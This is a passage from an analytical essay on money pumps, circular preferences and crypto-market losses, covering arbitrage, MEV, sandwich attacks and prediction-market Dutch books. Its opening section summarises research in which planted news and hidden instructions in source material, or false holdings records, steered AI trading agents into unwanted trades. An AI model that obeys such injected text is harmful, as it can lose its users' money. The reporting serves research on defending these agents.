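The worst result came from a false record of holdings. The fixed-step agent kept reading that it owned a stock, so it kept selling. The rules allowed it to sell shares it didn't have, and it built up a huge bet against the stock while the price was rising. It lost 61 percent of its money. Yan and colleagues falsely told the other agent that it owned none of a stock. It kept buying, the stock went up, and its return rose to 9.83 percent. An agent with consistent preferences could have made the same trades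 if given either false record. The month was too short, and the market too favorable, to show which kind of error costs more in general.

Changing an agent's decision is also easier than making it lose money. Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, tested teams of AI agents that traded Bitcoin and four US stocks over 61 days. False stories or hidden instructions in a tenth of the agents' source material changed 19 to 30 percent of the decisions an attacker would want to change. But in four of the five kinds of attack, the typical successful attack cost nothing because the new decision left the portfolio unchanged. For example, an order to sell has no effect if the portfolio holds none of the asset. Even an attack that changed 97 percent of the decisions an attacker would want to change cost a $100,000 portfolio only $43 per attempt on average.

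Attacks that lasted the whole period did more damage. One team beat a buy-and-hold strategy by 12.3 percentage points without interference, but by only 0.3 points when it read planted news throughout. No attacker in these tests had to collect the money. Someone running a real money pump would have to take the other side of the trades and get the agent to accept them.

Designers of trading agents have done little to prevent such errors. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs and found none that both checks the source of a news item and compares it with other sources. Three recent models each sold an entire position because of one fake headline. An expected-utility maximizer that believed the headline as firmly might have sold too.

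### The causes side by side

The figures in the table come from different periods and use different methods, so they don't add up to a total.

| Cause | Latest figure | Source | Would a consistent agent in the same position have lost too? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in at an exchange | About $6.3 billion at Binance, October 2026, before recoveries | Poireault | Yes |
| Compromised suppliers, tools and infrastructure | About 77% of losses, third quarter of 2026 | Hacken | Yes |
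| Wallet breaches | $207.6 million of $268.2 million, November 2026 | CertiK | Yes |
| Contract with a false record of repayments | About $1.01 million, October 2026 | SlowMist | Yes |
| Sandwich attacks | Average profit below $1 per attack, March 2026 | Analysis on Flashbots' forum | Yes, with the same order and tolerance |
| Order far too large for the pool | About $50 million, March 2026 | Post-mortems by Aave and CoW Swap | Yes after signing; unclear before |
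| Stranger's text treated as an order | $150,000–200,000, May 2026, mostly returned | OECD, BeInCrypto | Yes for Bankr's bot; unclear for Grok |
| Agent's lost memory of its balance | $250,000–441,000 on paper, February 2026 | ForkLog, SolanaFloor | Yes |
| False record of holdings, in an experiment | 61% of the portfolio in a month | Yan and colleagues | Yes |

### Losses that nobody counts

The trader's loss in the March 2026 swap would have ranked ninth on PeckShield's list of the year's ten largest hacks up to the end of October, as reported by InternetUA, ahead of the losses at Humanity Protocol ($31 million) and Step Finance ($28.9 million). The list covers only hacks, so it omits both the swap and the $191.7 million that holders of AI-agent tokens lost by trading.

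PeckShield's ten hacks make up 92.3 percent of its total for the year, so small losses barely affect it. A money pump that took three cents a cycle would have to run about 960 million times to match the hack at Step Finance. Such small losses would be spread over thousands of people, few of whom would report them.

Even a complete list of losses would not show whether the victims had incoherent preferences. SlowMist's entries give the target, what happened, the amount and the method of attack, but nothing about the victim's other preferences. Its 2,328 events are a sample of hacks rather than a random sample of all losses, and nobody has checked the victims for circular preferences. If the sample were random and a check of every victim had found no such preferences, a statistician could be 95 percent confident that they caused fewer than about 0.13 percent of losses.

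Traders with circular preferences may also have left before anyone looked. Suppose one newcomer in ten has them, and that such traders run out of money after a month on average, while everyone else stays for a year. With a steady flow of newcomers, their share of active traders would be

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

A survey of active traders would then find that fewer than one in a hundred had incoherent preferences, although a tenth of all newcomers had started out with them. Such traders could be just as scarce because few people have incoherent preferences to begin with. The lack of recorded cases doesn't show which explanation is right, since a database of hacks would look the same under both.

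### How to tell the explanations apart

Blockchain records are more useful here than those of most markets because they include the trades of people who have left. If losses drive out traders with circular preferences, money-losing loops of trades should be most common in the first weeks of accounts that soon emptied. If traders learn from their losses, they should stop making these loops but keep trading. If circular preferences are rare, loops should be rare even among newcomers.

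None of this would be conclusive. A person can open new addresses, so an apparent newcomer may have traded for years. Beginners also make many other mistakes, and a loop may be a response to news. But a clear difference between new and old accounts would still be better evidence than lists of thefts provide.

Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, don't show up in the ledger until someone offers the trades that would exploit them. An experimenter could ask traders which asset they prefer in each of several pairs, look for circular preferences, and then offer small swaps for real money. If many traders had circular preferences and kept paying to trade around the circle, exploiters would have been missing an opportunity. If many had them but stopped after a trade or two, such preferences would be common but hard to exploit.

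Trading programs allow a cleaner experiment because an owner can copy them exactly. She could carry out the replacement test by running two groups of copies with the same speed, security, information and slippage tolerance, and giving one group circular rules for exchanging three tokens. Any lasting difference in losses would come from the rules.

A researcher would still have to separate exploitation from waste. At a pool fee of 0.3 percent, a program that swaps its whole balance three times to complete a circle loses about 0.9 percent of it, even if nobody has noticed the pattern. One circle a day would lose about 24 percent in 30 days. An owner who checked the balance would notice, so trading programs with obvious circles probably don't last long, whether or not anyone exploits them. The losses would show that competitors had found the circle only if they exceeded the fees and the ordinary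 price impact of the program's own trades.

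## The nearest thing to a money pump in crypto markets

On Ethereum, Base and Polygon, bots make money by trading in circles. They swap one token for a second, the second for a third, and the third for the first, and end up with more than they started with. The other side of these trades is usually several parties, and each may have consistent preferences, even though together they seem to be in the same position as the agent that kept paying for its own apple.

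### A circle across three pools

Suppose that three automated pools trade the tokens A, B and C. For small trades, one A buys 2 B, one B buys 3 C, and one C buys 0.18 A. For each A that a trader sends round the circle, she gets back

2 × 3 × 0.18 = 1.08 A

With a fee of 0.3 percent in each pool, she would still get back about 1.07.

Larger trades return less per token, because each swap moves a price. Suppose the pools hold 1,000 A and 2,000 B, 2,000 B and 6,000 C, and 6,000 C and 1,080 A. Ignoring fees, a trader who puts in a units of A gets back

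1,080a / (1,000 + 3a)

Her profit is greatest when she puts in about 13.08 A. She then gets back 13.59, a gain of 0.51 A.

| Pool | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1,000 A, 2,000 B | 1,013.08 A, 1,974.18 B |
| B and C | 2,000 B, 6,000 C | 2,025.82 B, 5,923.54 C |
| C and A | 6,000 C, 1,080 A | 6,076.46 C, 1,066.41 A |

Together, the pools hold as much B and C as before but 0.51 less A, which is how a money pump leaves its victim. However, an agent with circular preferences would pay again on the next round, whereas the pools' prices have moved, so another A traded around the circle would return slightly less than one A.

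### Why nobody can pump a single pool

A pool that follows x · y = k accepts any trade that does not reduce the product of its holdings. An observer can describe it as an agent whose utility is x · y, which makes it indifferent between holdings with the same product. If a series of trades returns the pool's ETH to its starting amount, its USDC must also return to where it started, or end slightly higher because of fees. In the example, each pool's product is the same before and after the circular trade, so no pool has lost anything by its own utility function.

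*Axioms for Constant Function Market Makers* (2022) studies such formulas in general. It assumes that a pool's rule depends only on what the pool holds now, not on its past trades. This family includes the rule x · y = k and a logarithmic rule that the economist Robin Hanson designed for prediction markets. The assumption matters because a pool whose prices depended on its history might sell a token and then buy it back at a higher price.

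*An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets* (2023) shows how to convert a pool's formula into a program that sells bets, and the reverse, without losing the properties that the axioms require. Its closest precursor is a 2007 design by Chen and Pennock for a program with a fixed belief and a risk-averse utility function, which accepts trades that keep its expected utility constant. Suppose such a program gives two outcomes a probability of 0.5 each and has logarithmic utility. If it will have x dollars after one outcome and y dollars after the other, its expected utility is

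0.5 · ln x + 0.5 · ln y = 0.5 · ln(x · y)

This stays constant exactly when x · y does, so in a market for bets on two outcomes, the pool formula is the trading rule of a coherent agent.

### Who opens the circle, and who pays

The three pools resemble the company board whose majority votes form a cycle even though each member's preferences are consistent. But something must first have made the pools' prices inconsistent with one another.

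Suppose the pools' prices originally agreed, so that one C bought a sixth of an A. A buyer then spent 40.77 A in the pool for C and A and received 235.38 C. At the other pools' prices, that C was worth only 39.23 A, so she overpaid by 1.54 A. The bot that trades round the circle collects 0.51 A of this. The pools keep the other 1.03 A, if we value their holdings at the original prices. Both gains come from the buyer's loss on one large purchase, which reveals no circular preference. An expected-utility maximizer who sent the same order to the same pool would have overpaid by the same amount.

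Most real circular trades seem to start this way. In *The Origins of MEV*, Seoev, Belousov and colleagues (2026) examined 2,526 of these trades, made on Polygon over about 12 hours in February 2026. They replayed earlier transactions in different combinations to measure how much each had added to the profit. In 96.7 percent of cases, a single transaction accounted for more than 70 percent of the positive contributions. That figure may be somewhat too high, because they attribute 23 percent of the trades, worth less than 4 percent of the profit, to price gaps that existed before the period they searched.

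New tokens also create opportunities for circular trades, because prices in their pools have had little time to settle. Wu and Öz found that two tokens launched in September 2025 appeared in 19.3 percent of all circular trades on Base over the following four weeks.

A single depositor who had funded all three pools would come closer to the agent with the apple. Her own programs would be trading in a circle, and the bot's 0.51 A would come entirely out of her deposits. Even then, the fault would lie in dividing the work between programs that set their prices independently, which she could do without ranking the tokens in a circle herself.

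The profits vary enormously between blockchains. *There Will Be Spam* covers September 2023 to July 2025, and Seoev and colleagues cover four weeks of March 2026:

| Blockchain | Circular trades | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethereum | 1.68 million | About 261,350 ETH |
| Base | 14.44 million | About 1,480 ETH |
| Optimism | 4.34 million | About 64 ETH |
| Polygon | 360,026 | $334,799 |

The Ethereum total is worth about $545 million at the ETH price of March 2026. It is net of transaction fees but may include money that the searchers passed on to block builders. The average trade brought in only about 93 cents on Polygon, and about 20 cents on Base at the same ETH price.

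Many bots that look for circles lose money. *There Will Be Spam* reports that bots using probabilistic search on Optimism and Base lost a combined 59 ETH or so on arbitrage, after counting fees for failed attempts. They paid too much to search, which is a different fault from having circular preferences among tokens.

### A certain profit on Yes and No

Polymarket is a prediction market that settles its trades on Polygon. For each question, users trade Yes shares, which pay $1 if the event happens, and No shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. If Yes costs 48 cents and No costs 47, a trader can buy both for 95 cents and is certain to receive $1. The prices, read as probabilities, add up to 0.95 instead of 1, so they are open to a Dutch book.

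In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) looked for traders who had profited from such gaps in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. They grouped trades that the same address made within about an hour, then looked for complete sets of shares that it had bought for less than their guaranteed payout or sold for more. They estimated that traders made $39.6 million this way. About $10.6 million came from Yes and No shares in the same question, and about $29 million from events with several possible outcomes, such as an election with many candidates. Pairs of related events brought in less than $100,000. The most successful account made $2 million.

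Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, counted more strictly and found only $291,424 for the same period. They left out price gaps between Yes and No shares in the same question, because Polymarket keeps a single list of orders for both. An offer to sell Yes at 48 cents also appears on the list as an offer to buy No at 52. If somebody then offers No at 47, the system matches the two orders at once, so nobody gets the chance to buy both shares for 95 cents. To check this, they examined 308 million messages from the exchange over a week in May 2026 and found 20 mismatches, which they attributed to the data feed.

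Much of the $10.6 million therefore probably came from prices that moved between trades. A trader might buy Yes at 48 cents and then, after some news half an hour later, buy No at 47. She has locked in five cents, but she did not make a Dutch book against anyone, because she was exposed to a loss until the news came.

The methods also differ for events with several outcomes. Saguillo and colleagues let a trader leave out unlikely outcomes, and estimated what the missing shares would have cost. Gebele and colleagues required the trader to assemble a complete set within ten minutes, or to buy shares and convert them into others through Polymarket's own software within about ten seconds. They found about $1.12 million over a longer period, covering 32,702 events listed up to the end of 2025 and a sample of older ones. The stricter count is better evidence of Dutch books, although it will miss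 some traders who assembled their sets slowly.

### How consistent bettors produce inconsistent prices

Suppose exactly one of three candidates, A, B and C, will win an election. Three bettors have these degrees of belief:

| Bettor | A wins | B wins | C wins | Offers to sell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.25 | Yes on A at 40 cents |
| Bob | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.22 | Yes on B at 35 cents |
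| Cai | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.18 | Yes on C at 20 cents |

Each bettor's degrees of belief add up to 1, and each expects to gain two cents per share. A fourth trader buys one share from each of them for a total of 95 cents and is certain to collect a dollar. If A wins, Ann loses 60 cents, Bob gains 35 and Cai gains 20. Whoever wins, the three lose five cents between them, so the fourth trader has made a Dutch book against the group even though each member is coherent.

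A single program that sold shares in all three candidates could avoid this. Under Hanson's logarithmic rule, for example, the prices of all the outcomes always add up to one dollar. Until late 2022, Polymarket used automated pools, but each yes-or-no question had its own. Gebele and colleagues found gaps between these pools that lasted more than a day.

Such gaps can persist even when everyone can see them, because collecting the money takes time. A trader who buys all three Yes shares has to wait for the election to get her dollar. If the set costs 99 cents and the election is six months away, she earns about 2 percent a year. A trader with No shares can get money back sooner. A No share on A and a No share on B together pay $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins, the same as a dollar plus a Yes share on C. Polymarket's software lets her swap the two No shares for the dollar and the Yes share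 immediately, but doesn't allow the reverse.

In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 price gaps in the direction the software can convert and 2,098 in the direction it can't. More than half of the gaps they timed lasted at least 50 minutes. Traders quickly exploit inconsistent prices where the exchange lets them collect the profit at once, but otherwise often leave them alone.

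Prices on related questions can also become inconsistent, because each question has its own list of orders. A basketball team that wins by two points or more has certainly won, so a bet on the larger margin should never cost more than a bet on the win. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) found 290 violations of this kind of rule in 173 games. The typical violation lasted 16 seconds, and in about three quarters of them a trader could have traded an average of only 15 shares.

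Cheng and colleagues found only seven gaps within single questions. A trader who put $100 into each would have made $210. Most of that came from one game that had become so one-sided that the professional traders withdrew and left old orders behind. Some of these gaps may be errors in the data feed, as Gebele and colleagues suggest. Where the gaps were real, the people who had placed the old orders lost money because they were slow.

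### A consistent pool that loses anyway

An automated pool is slow in the same way. *Partially Active Automated Market Makers* (2026) explains that large exchanges outside the blockchain often set the price of a token first. A pool has no access to those prices, so its own price stays the same until somebody trades with it.

Suppose the pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, and the price of ETH elsewhere jumps from 2,000 to 2,100 USDC. An arbitrageur buys 24.10 ETH from the pool for 49,390 USDC, which raises the pool's price to 2,100. He sells the ETH elsewhere for 50,610 USDC and keeps 1,220 before fees, about 0.03 percent of the pool's value.

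In general, if the outside price changes by a fraction r, the arbitrageur's gain as a share of the pool's original value is

(2 + r − 2√(1 + r)) / 2 ≈ r² / 8

The average of r² over a day is roughly σ², where σ is the daily volatility, so the pool loses about σ²/8 of its value a day. With a volatility of 5 percent, this is 0.031 percent a day, or about 11 percent over a year. *Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (2022) introduced this way of measuring the loss. *Optimal Dynamic Fees for Automated Market Makers* (2026) accounts for fees by multiplying σ²/8 mainly by the chance that a price gap is large enough to be worth trading on. Ordinary traders also pay fees to the pool, so depositors may still come out ahead.

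If the price falls back to 2,000 the next day, an arbitrageur sells the pool 24.10 ETH and makes another 1,190 USDC. The pool then holds exactly what it held at the start. It has lost money only by comparison with an owner who made the same trades at outside prices, selling 24.10 ETH at 2,100 and buying it back at 2,000. That owner would be 2,410 USDC richer, the same amount the arbitrageurs gained in total.

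The pool's preferences between ETH and USDC were consistent throughout, but that did not protect it from traders with newer prices.

In July 2025 Base began settling the order of transactions every 200 milliseconds instead of every two seconds. *Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain* (2026) reports that arbitrageurs' gross profit from the pools it studied then fell from $10,200 to $7,200 a day, although they traded more than twice as often. Other market conditions also changed, so the faster blocks may not explain the whole fall. After blockchain fees, the arbitrageurs' profit rose from $4,500 to $6,300 a day. On Ethereum, which has 12-second blocks, arbitrageurs pay about 96 percent of their profits to the validators who propose the blocks.

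Bots can make more money by trading against outdated prices than by making circular trades. Arbitrum sells traders access to an express lane that gets their transactions processed sooner. According to *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (2025), the buyers' profits from circular trades would not have covered the price of access, but their profits from other arbitrage could have.

### Looking for one trader's own circle

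None of these losses depends on a single trader with circular preferences. Economists look for such people by examining what a person bought at different prices. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) gives an example. A buyer spends $11 on one basket of goods when she could have had another for $8. Later, at different prices, she spends $9 on that other basket when she could have had the original for $7. Each time she passed up a cheaper basket, so she appears to prefer each basket to the other. A middleman who bought each basket at its lower price and sold it to her at the price she paid would make $11 + $9 − $8 − $7 = $5.

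The method would be hard to apply to a blockchain. A circle can involve any number of purchases, so just 20 purchases give more than 10¹⁷ possible circles to check. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) measures the total money an arbitrageur could extract, which avoids checking each circle. A more serious problem is that the method suits people who buy things to use them, whereas someone who buys tokens to resell them may have changed her forecast between purchases.

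Two searches of research preprints in late 2026 found no on-chain loss that anyone had traced to a single trader's circular preferences. This is weak evidence that no such losses exist, because the searches did not cover news reports or forums, and few researchers have looked for them.

Saguillo and colleagues describe a Polymarket user who bought Yes and No shares in the same question for less than two cents each and made $58,983. If one person sold both, that seller accepted under four cents for a pair of shares certain to pay a dollar. This would be the clearest Dutch book in these records, unless the seller mistyped a price or sold the two shares at different times. The ledger shows which addresses sold the shares, so somebody could check whether both came from the same one.

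Gebele and colleagues found another odd case, in which three addresses made $381,748 within seven minutes on 12 December 2025. They left it out of their total because they suspected coordinated transfers. If the same people were on both sides, they only moved their own money.

The closest match to a money pump might be found among the badly written pools that security firms record as software flaws. If a pool rounded every swap slightly in the trader's favor, anyone could repeatedly swap ETH for USDC and back, leaving the pool with a little less each time, much like the contract that sells a token for $1.00 and buys it back for $1.10.

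## Whether competition exposes or protects an inconsistent trader

If a pool rounds every swap in the trader's favor, bots will compete to drain it. But sellers who compete for an inconsistent customer have to undercut each other, so she may lose nothing. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves a theorem along these lines, which counts against the view that exploitation is worst where competition is fiercest.

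*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018), a set of lecture slides, starts with someone who would pay $10 million for an apple because she thinks eating one will save her life. In a competitive market, she pays the same price as everyone else. But if she thinks that only one farm's apples will save her, and the farmer knows it, he can charge her the full $10 million.

### A trader who changes her mind overnight

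The theorem concerns time-inconsistent preferences, which change as time passes, so that a person abandons plans she made earlier even though she has learned nothing new. In Laibson's main example, a trader lives for three days and consumes c₁, c₂ and c₃. On day 1 she ranks plans by

U₁ = ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)

and on day 2 by

U₂ = ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

On day 1 the trader gives days 2 and 3 equal weight, but on day 2 she gives day 3 only half as much weight as day 2. She doesn't foresee this change.

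She starts with 3 units for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3, or (3, 2, 1). A sole arbitrageur knows that she would like days 2 and 3 to be equal, so he offers her (2.91, 1.46, 1.46), which is just good enough for her to accept. The next morning she wants twice as much for that day as for the day after, so he offers (1.84, 0.92) for what she has left. She accepts again and ends up consuming (2.91, 1.84, 0.92), less on every day than she started with. The arbitrageur has gained about a third of a unit.

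Now suppose that arbitrageurs compete until they exchange a unit on any day for a unit on any other:

| | Sole arbitrageur | Competing arbitrageurs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After the first trade | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After the second trade | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

She changes her mind just as before, but the second trade simply undoes the first.

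A trader with the same changing preferences who foresaw the change would be safe even from the sole arbitrageur. She would know that on day 2 she will insist on twice as much for that day as for the next. The cheapest plan she would accept that fits this pattern is (3, 2, 1), so he can't profit from her. The trader who doesn't foresee the change therefore loses because she misjudges herself, and better self-knowledge would stop her losses without making her preferences more consistent.

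### Why fixed prices protect her

Laibson and Yariv allow consumers to have any beliefs about their own future behavior. They show that in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, set out the assumptions behind this result. Prices stay fixed, and everyone knows current and future prices. Preferences are also time-separable, meaning that utility is a sum of separate terms for each day, so what a consumer ate yesterday has no effect on what she wants today.

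Someone who always wants more will spend everything she has. If she starts with e₁, e₂ and e₃ and the prices are p₁, p₂ and p₃, her final consumption must satisfy

p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃

If she ended up with less on one day and no more on any other, the left side would be smaller than the right.

Without time-separability, a person may choose not to spend everything. Selden and Wei adapt an example from Laibson and Yariv in which a consumer cares on day 1 only about c₃, but on day 2 maximizes

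ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂

Suppose α is 0.5, a unit costs the same every day, and she has one unit to spend. If she keeps it all, she will consume it on day 2 and leave nothing for day 3. If she throws half away on day 1, she will save the other half for day 3, as she wanted. She has made herself poorer to control her later choices, and no exploiter has gained.

The theorem also makes inconsistency hard to detect. One of Selden and Wei's formulas implies that Laibson's trader behaves in a competitive market exactly like someone who always maximizes ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃. With six units to spend at equal prices, that person also chooses (3, 2, 1). Laibson and Yariv note that the absence of Dutch books therefore doesn't distinguish standard preferences from others, but they derive other tests that can.

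Laibson's trader has a consistent ranking at any one time, so the theorem doesn't directly cover someone who ranks apples, bananas and carrots in a circle. But competition among fruit sellers would help such a trader too. If one seller asks a penny to swap her apple for a banana, a rival can ask half a penny, and the price will fall until it barely covers the cost of making the swap.

### Losses that competition leaves in place

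Trading costs weaken this protection. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that trading costs make Dutch books plausible again, but only for people who are wrong about their own future behavior. Suppose each swap in the competitive example costs 1 percent. The trader gives up 0.5 units on day 2 for 0.495 on day 3, then changes her mind and swaps the 0.495 back for about 0.49. She ends with (3, 1.99, 1), a loss of about 0.01 units on day 2. She would not have made the first swap if she had foreseen the second.

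Competition can also make a trader worse off at every point in her life without any Dutch book. If Laibson's trader starts with (2.5, 2, 1.5), competitive trading takes her to (3, 1.5, 1.5) and then to (3, 2, 1). She still consumes six units in total, but on each of the three days she prefers what she started with to (3, 2, 1). On day 2 she has less to look forward to, and on day 3 she has less to eat.

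Foresight doesn't help here. If she refused to trade on day 1, she would still trade on day 2 and end up with about (2.5, 2.33, 1.17), which on day 1 she likes even less than (3, 2, 1). She would need a contract that binds her later choices. Laibson warns that such a contract works only if she knows she needs it and no third party helps her undo it. A smart contract could lock up her savings until day 3, but a lender might let her borrow against them.

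### Hidden charges

Laibson's slides also summarize a model by Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in which competition fails to remove charges that customers overlook. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to provide, 60 percent of customers don't foresee $90 in extra fees, and the rest avoid the fees with effort they value at $10. Competition drives banks' profits to zero, so the advertised price is

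100 − 0.6 × 90 = $46

The unwary customers pay $136 in total. The careful ones pay $46 and some effort, and the unwary subsidize them.

An honest bank would have to charge $100. If it explained the hidden fees to its rivals' customers, they would stay where they were and start avoiding the fees, so no bank gains by educating customers. Experiments on eBay suggest that buyers overlook such charges. In 80 auctions run by Hossain and Morgan, those with free shipping brought in $7.54 on average, and those with a $3.99 shipping charge brought in $10.14 including the shipping.

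Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka, in *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, describe a worse case, from a 2010 model of lending by Heidhues and Köszegi. A customer takes out a loan intending to repay it promptly, but when the first payment is due, she gives later payments only half their proper weight. Suppose the burden of paying x dollars at one time is 0.01x². Competing lenders will offer her $150, which she can repay either with $86.60 at the first date or with $50 then and $100 later. When the first payment is due, both options seem equally burdensome to her, at 75, so the lender can get her to choose the second by adding a tiny discount.

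If she expects to give later payments a weight of even 0.51, she will be sure she'll choose the single payment, and the loan will look like a bargain. But she ends up repaying the full $150. By her original standards, her net benefit is 150 − 125 = 25, instead of the 75 she expected. A customer who knew her own weakness would have borrowed $100, repaid it in two installments of $50, and had a benefit of 50.

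The lender makes no profit, so nobody has used the borrower as a money pump in the usual sense, yet she has borrowed too much and repaid it badly. The size of her mistake hardly matters, because someone who expects a weight of 0.51 gets the same loan as someone who expects 1. This is a problem for the claim that an agent only has to be consistent enough, since a small error in predicting her own behavior can cost her as much as a large one if a lender designs the contract around it.

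In some markets, firms can keep the profit from hidden charges despite competition. Heidhues and colleagues consider people who don't want the product but will take a sign-up bonus and avoid the fees. Suppose an account costs $50 to provide and hidden fees bring in $200 from each unwary customer. If everyone were unwary, competition would force banks to pay new customers a $150 bonus. But if nine applicants in ten only want the bonus and can collect it without effort, a bank that offers one loses money. The advertised price stays at zero and each bank keeps $150 per customer. Bonuses are probably even harder to offer on a blockchain, where one person can collect them at thousands of addresses.

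Crypto wallets may also have a hidden charge. *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part I* (Rosenmayr and Samadi, 2026) reports that people who swap tokens in MetaMask pay priority fees averaging about $1.20 per transaction, up from about $0.15 in early 2024. These fees go to block builders for faster or better placement. Services that pass orders to builders usually get 90 percent of the fees refunded, which would be $1.08 of the $1.20, but MetaMask's users generally don't receive the refunds. Wallets often suggest the fee and most users accept it, so a wallet that shares in the refunds earns more by suggesting a higher fee.

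According to *Combined refunds*, a post on Flashbots' forum, builders introduced the refund system in 2023 so that searchers' payments could go back to the users whose trades had created the opportunities. From 2024, other services used it to send part of users' own fees to wallets and similar businesses. If a user pays 10 ETH for priority and the service has asked for 60 percent back, the builder places the transaction as if she had paid 4 ETH, so she gets less priority than she paid for.

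### When searchers compete for a place in the queue

In Laibson's example, competing arbitrageurs have to offer the trader better terms because she can choose between them. The victim of a sandwich attack can't choose between attackers, because she has already signed an order that states the worst price she will accept. One capable attacker can push her all the way to that price, and adding more attackers can't push her past it. The builder sells the place just before her order, and the attackers compete for it.

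Mizrach and Yoshida (2025), in *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering*, trace the money in an attack from 10 May 2025. The victim spent 0.83 ETH on a token called RATO and received about 6 percent less than without the attack. The attacker took in $128.34, paid $124.03 in costs, mostly to the block builder, and kept $4.32.

This split is typical. Mizrach and Yoshida counted 124,946 sandwich attacks in October 2024. The attackers paid about $7.89 million in fees on their closing trades and made a net profit of $337,279. In a 30-day period up to March 2026, attackers' costs were $1.404 million, according to *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*. Corrected for the three accounting errors, their profits were about $49,000, roughly 3 percent of what they took. Some of the fees went to builders and proposers and the network destroyed the rest, so none went to the victims.

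More competition changes how the attackers and builders divide the money. In 2026 a new rival challenged the operator known as jaredfromsubway, who had long dominated sandwich attacks. Rosenmayr and Samadi found that within four weeks, jaredfromsubway was paying about three times as much in priority fees per dollar of trading. They think a bidding war probably caused the increase. The rival seems to pass all its profits to one builder, and the same team may run both.

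Much of the money then goes to the proposers through the builders' auction. In *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II* (2026), Rosenmayr and Samadi put proposers' income from blocks since the start of 2024 at $1.36 billion. Builders kept another $404 million before refunds. These totals include ordinary fees as well as the proceeds of attacks and arbitrage. Rosenmayr and Samadi work for Greenfield, which has invested in CoW Protocol and in the parent company of Titan, the leading builder.

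Searchers can keep more of their profit when there are few of them. Rosenmayr and Samadi estimate that searchers who arbitrage between Ethereum and outside exchanges pay out about 90 percent of their profit on average, but as little as 70 percent on the largest opportunities. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) found that 19 searchers made $233.8 million from this trade between August 2023 and March 2025, and that three of them took three quarters of it.

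Sandwich attacks change their victims' behavior. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) followed people who suffered one between November 2024 and February 2025. Around 40 percent switched to private channels within 60 days, and the share was 54 percent among those attacked repeatedly. Some victims might have switched anyway, since most trading now goes through private channels, but switching is what the narrow-incompetence view predicts.

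### When traders sell the opportunity themselves

A trader can get money back if searchers have to bid for her order instead of for a place in the block. In an order-flow auction, a private service shows pending orders to searchers, who bid for the right to trade immediately after an order. One such service, MEV Blocker, requires the builder to return 90 percent of the winning bid to the user and pay the other 10 percent to the proposer, according to CoW Protocol's *Order flow auction*. The service removes the signatures from orders and mixes in fake orders, so searchers can't simply submit the real ones themselves.

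In the earlier example, the buyer spent 100,000 USDC in a pool and overpaid by about 4,762. An arbitrageur could collect that amount by trading right after her. If searchers bid 90 percent of it, the winner pays 4,286, of which she gets back 3,857, about four fifths of her loss. If she sends the same order through the public queue, the same bid goes to the builder.

*Private MEV Protection RPCs* (2025) sent identical transactions through four of these services and found that they differed significantly in how they worked and how effective they were. Two of the four, Blink and Merkle, have since merged. Refunds often arrive in bulk long after the trade, so the ledger doesn't show how much each user recovered.

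On exchanges like CoW Swap, solvers compete to fill each order. Yuminaga, Chen and Sui (2025), in *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes*, compared what three such exchanges paid on trades between August 2023 and February 2024 with what a single Uniswap pool would have paid. For swaps between ETH and USDC worth more than 100 ETH, solvers delivered at least 1 percent more than an older type of pool. Against a newer pool, CoW Swap's advantage on large trades was usually above 0.2 percent, and UniswapX's was between zero and 0.1 percent. UniswapX trades below 5 ETH tended to match the newer pool or do slightly worse.

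Two solvers handled more than 90 percent of UniswapX's volume, while CoW Swap's largest solver handled only 25 percent. This is consistent with competition between solvers helping traders, but three exchanges are too few to establish that it does. Adding solvers may not always help. *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges* (2026) cites a model by Chitra and colleagues in which restricting entry can be best. Competition also helps only if the good bids get through, and they did not in the swap of 12 March 2026.

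### How competition would treat circular preferences

Suppose a program holds $10,000 and will give up as much as 1 percent to exchange A for B, B for C, or C for A. If it announces these limits and accepts the first trade that meets them, searchers will take the full 1 percent each time and compete only over who gets the trade. A circle of three trades then costs the program about $297. If it instead requests quotes from several dealers and takes the best, and the dealers' costs are 0.1 percent per trade, a circle costs about $30. At one circle a day, the program would lose 60 percent of its money in 30 days in the first case and 9 percent in the second.

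The program's preferences are equally circular in both cases. More searchers would make it more likely that someone discovers this. After that, other searchers can't raise the cost above the program's own limits, and competing dealers would lower it. More competition therefore increases punishment only by making discovery more likely. An agent would lose the most if it dealt with a single counterparty, as with an obscure token that only one dealer trades, or if it publicly committed to its limits.

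An owner who saw the program losing 60 percent a month would want to fix it. The cheapest remedy might be to ask for quotes, much as victims of sandwich attacks switch to private channels. That would cut the loss per circle by about nine tenths, but the program would still prefer B to A, C to B and A to C.

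## What safe trading with money implies about other preferences

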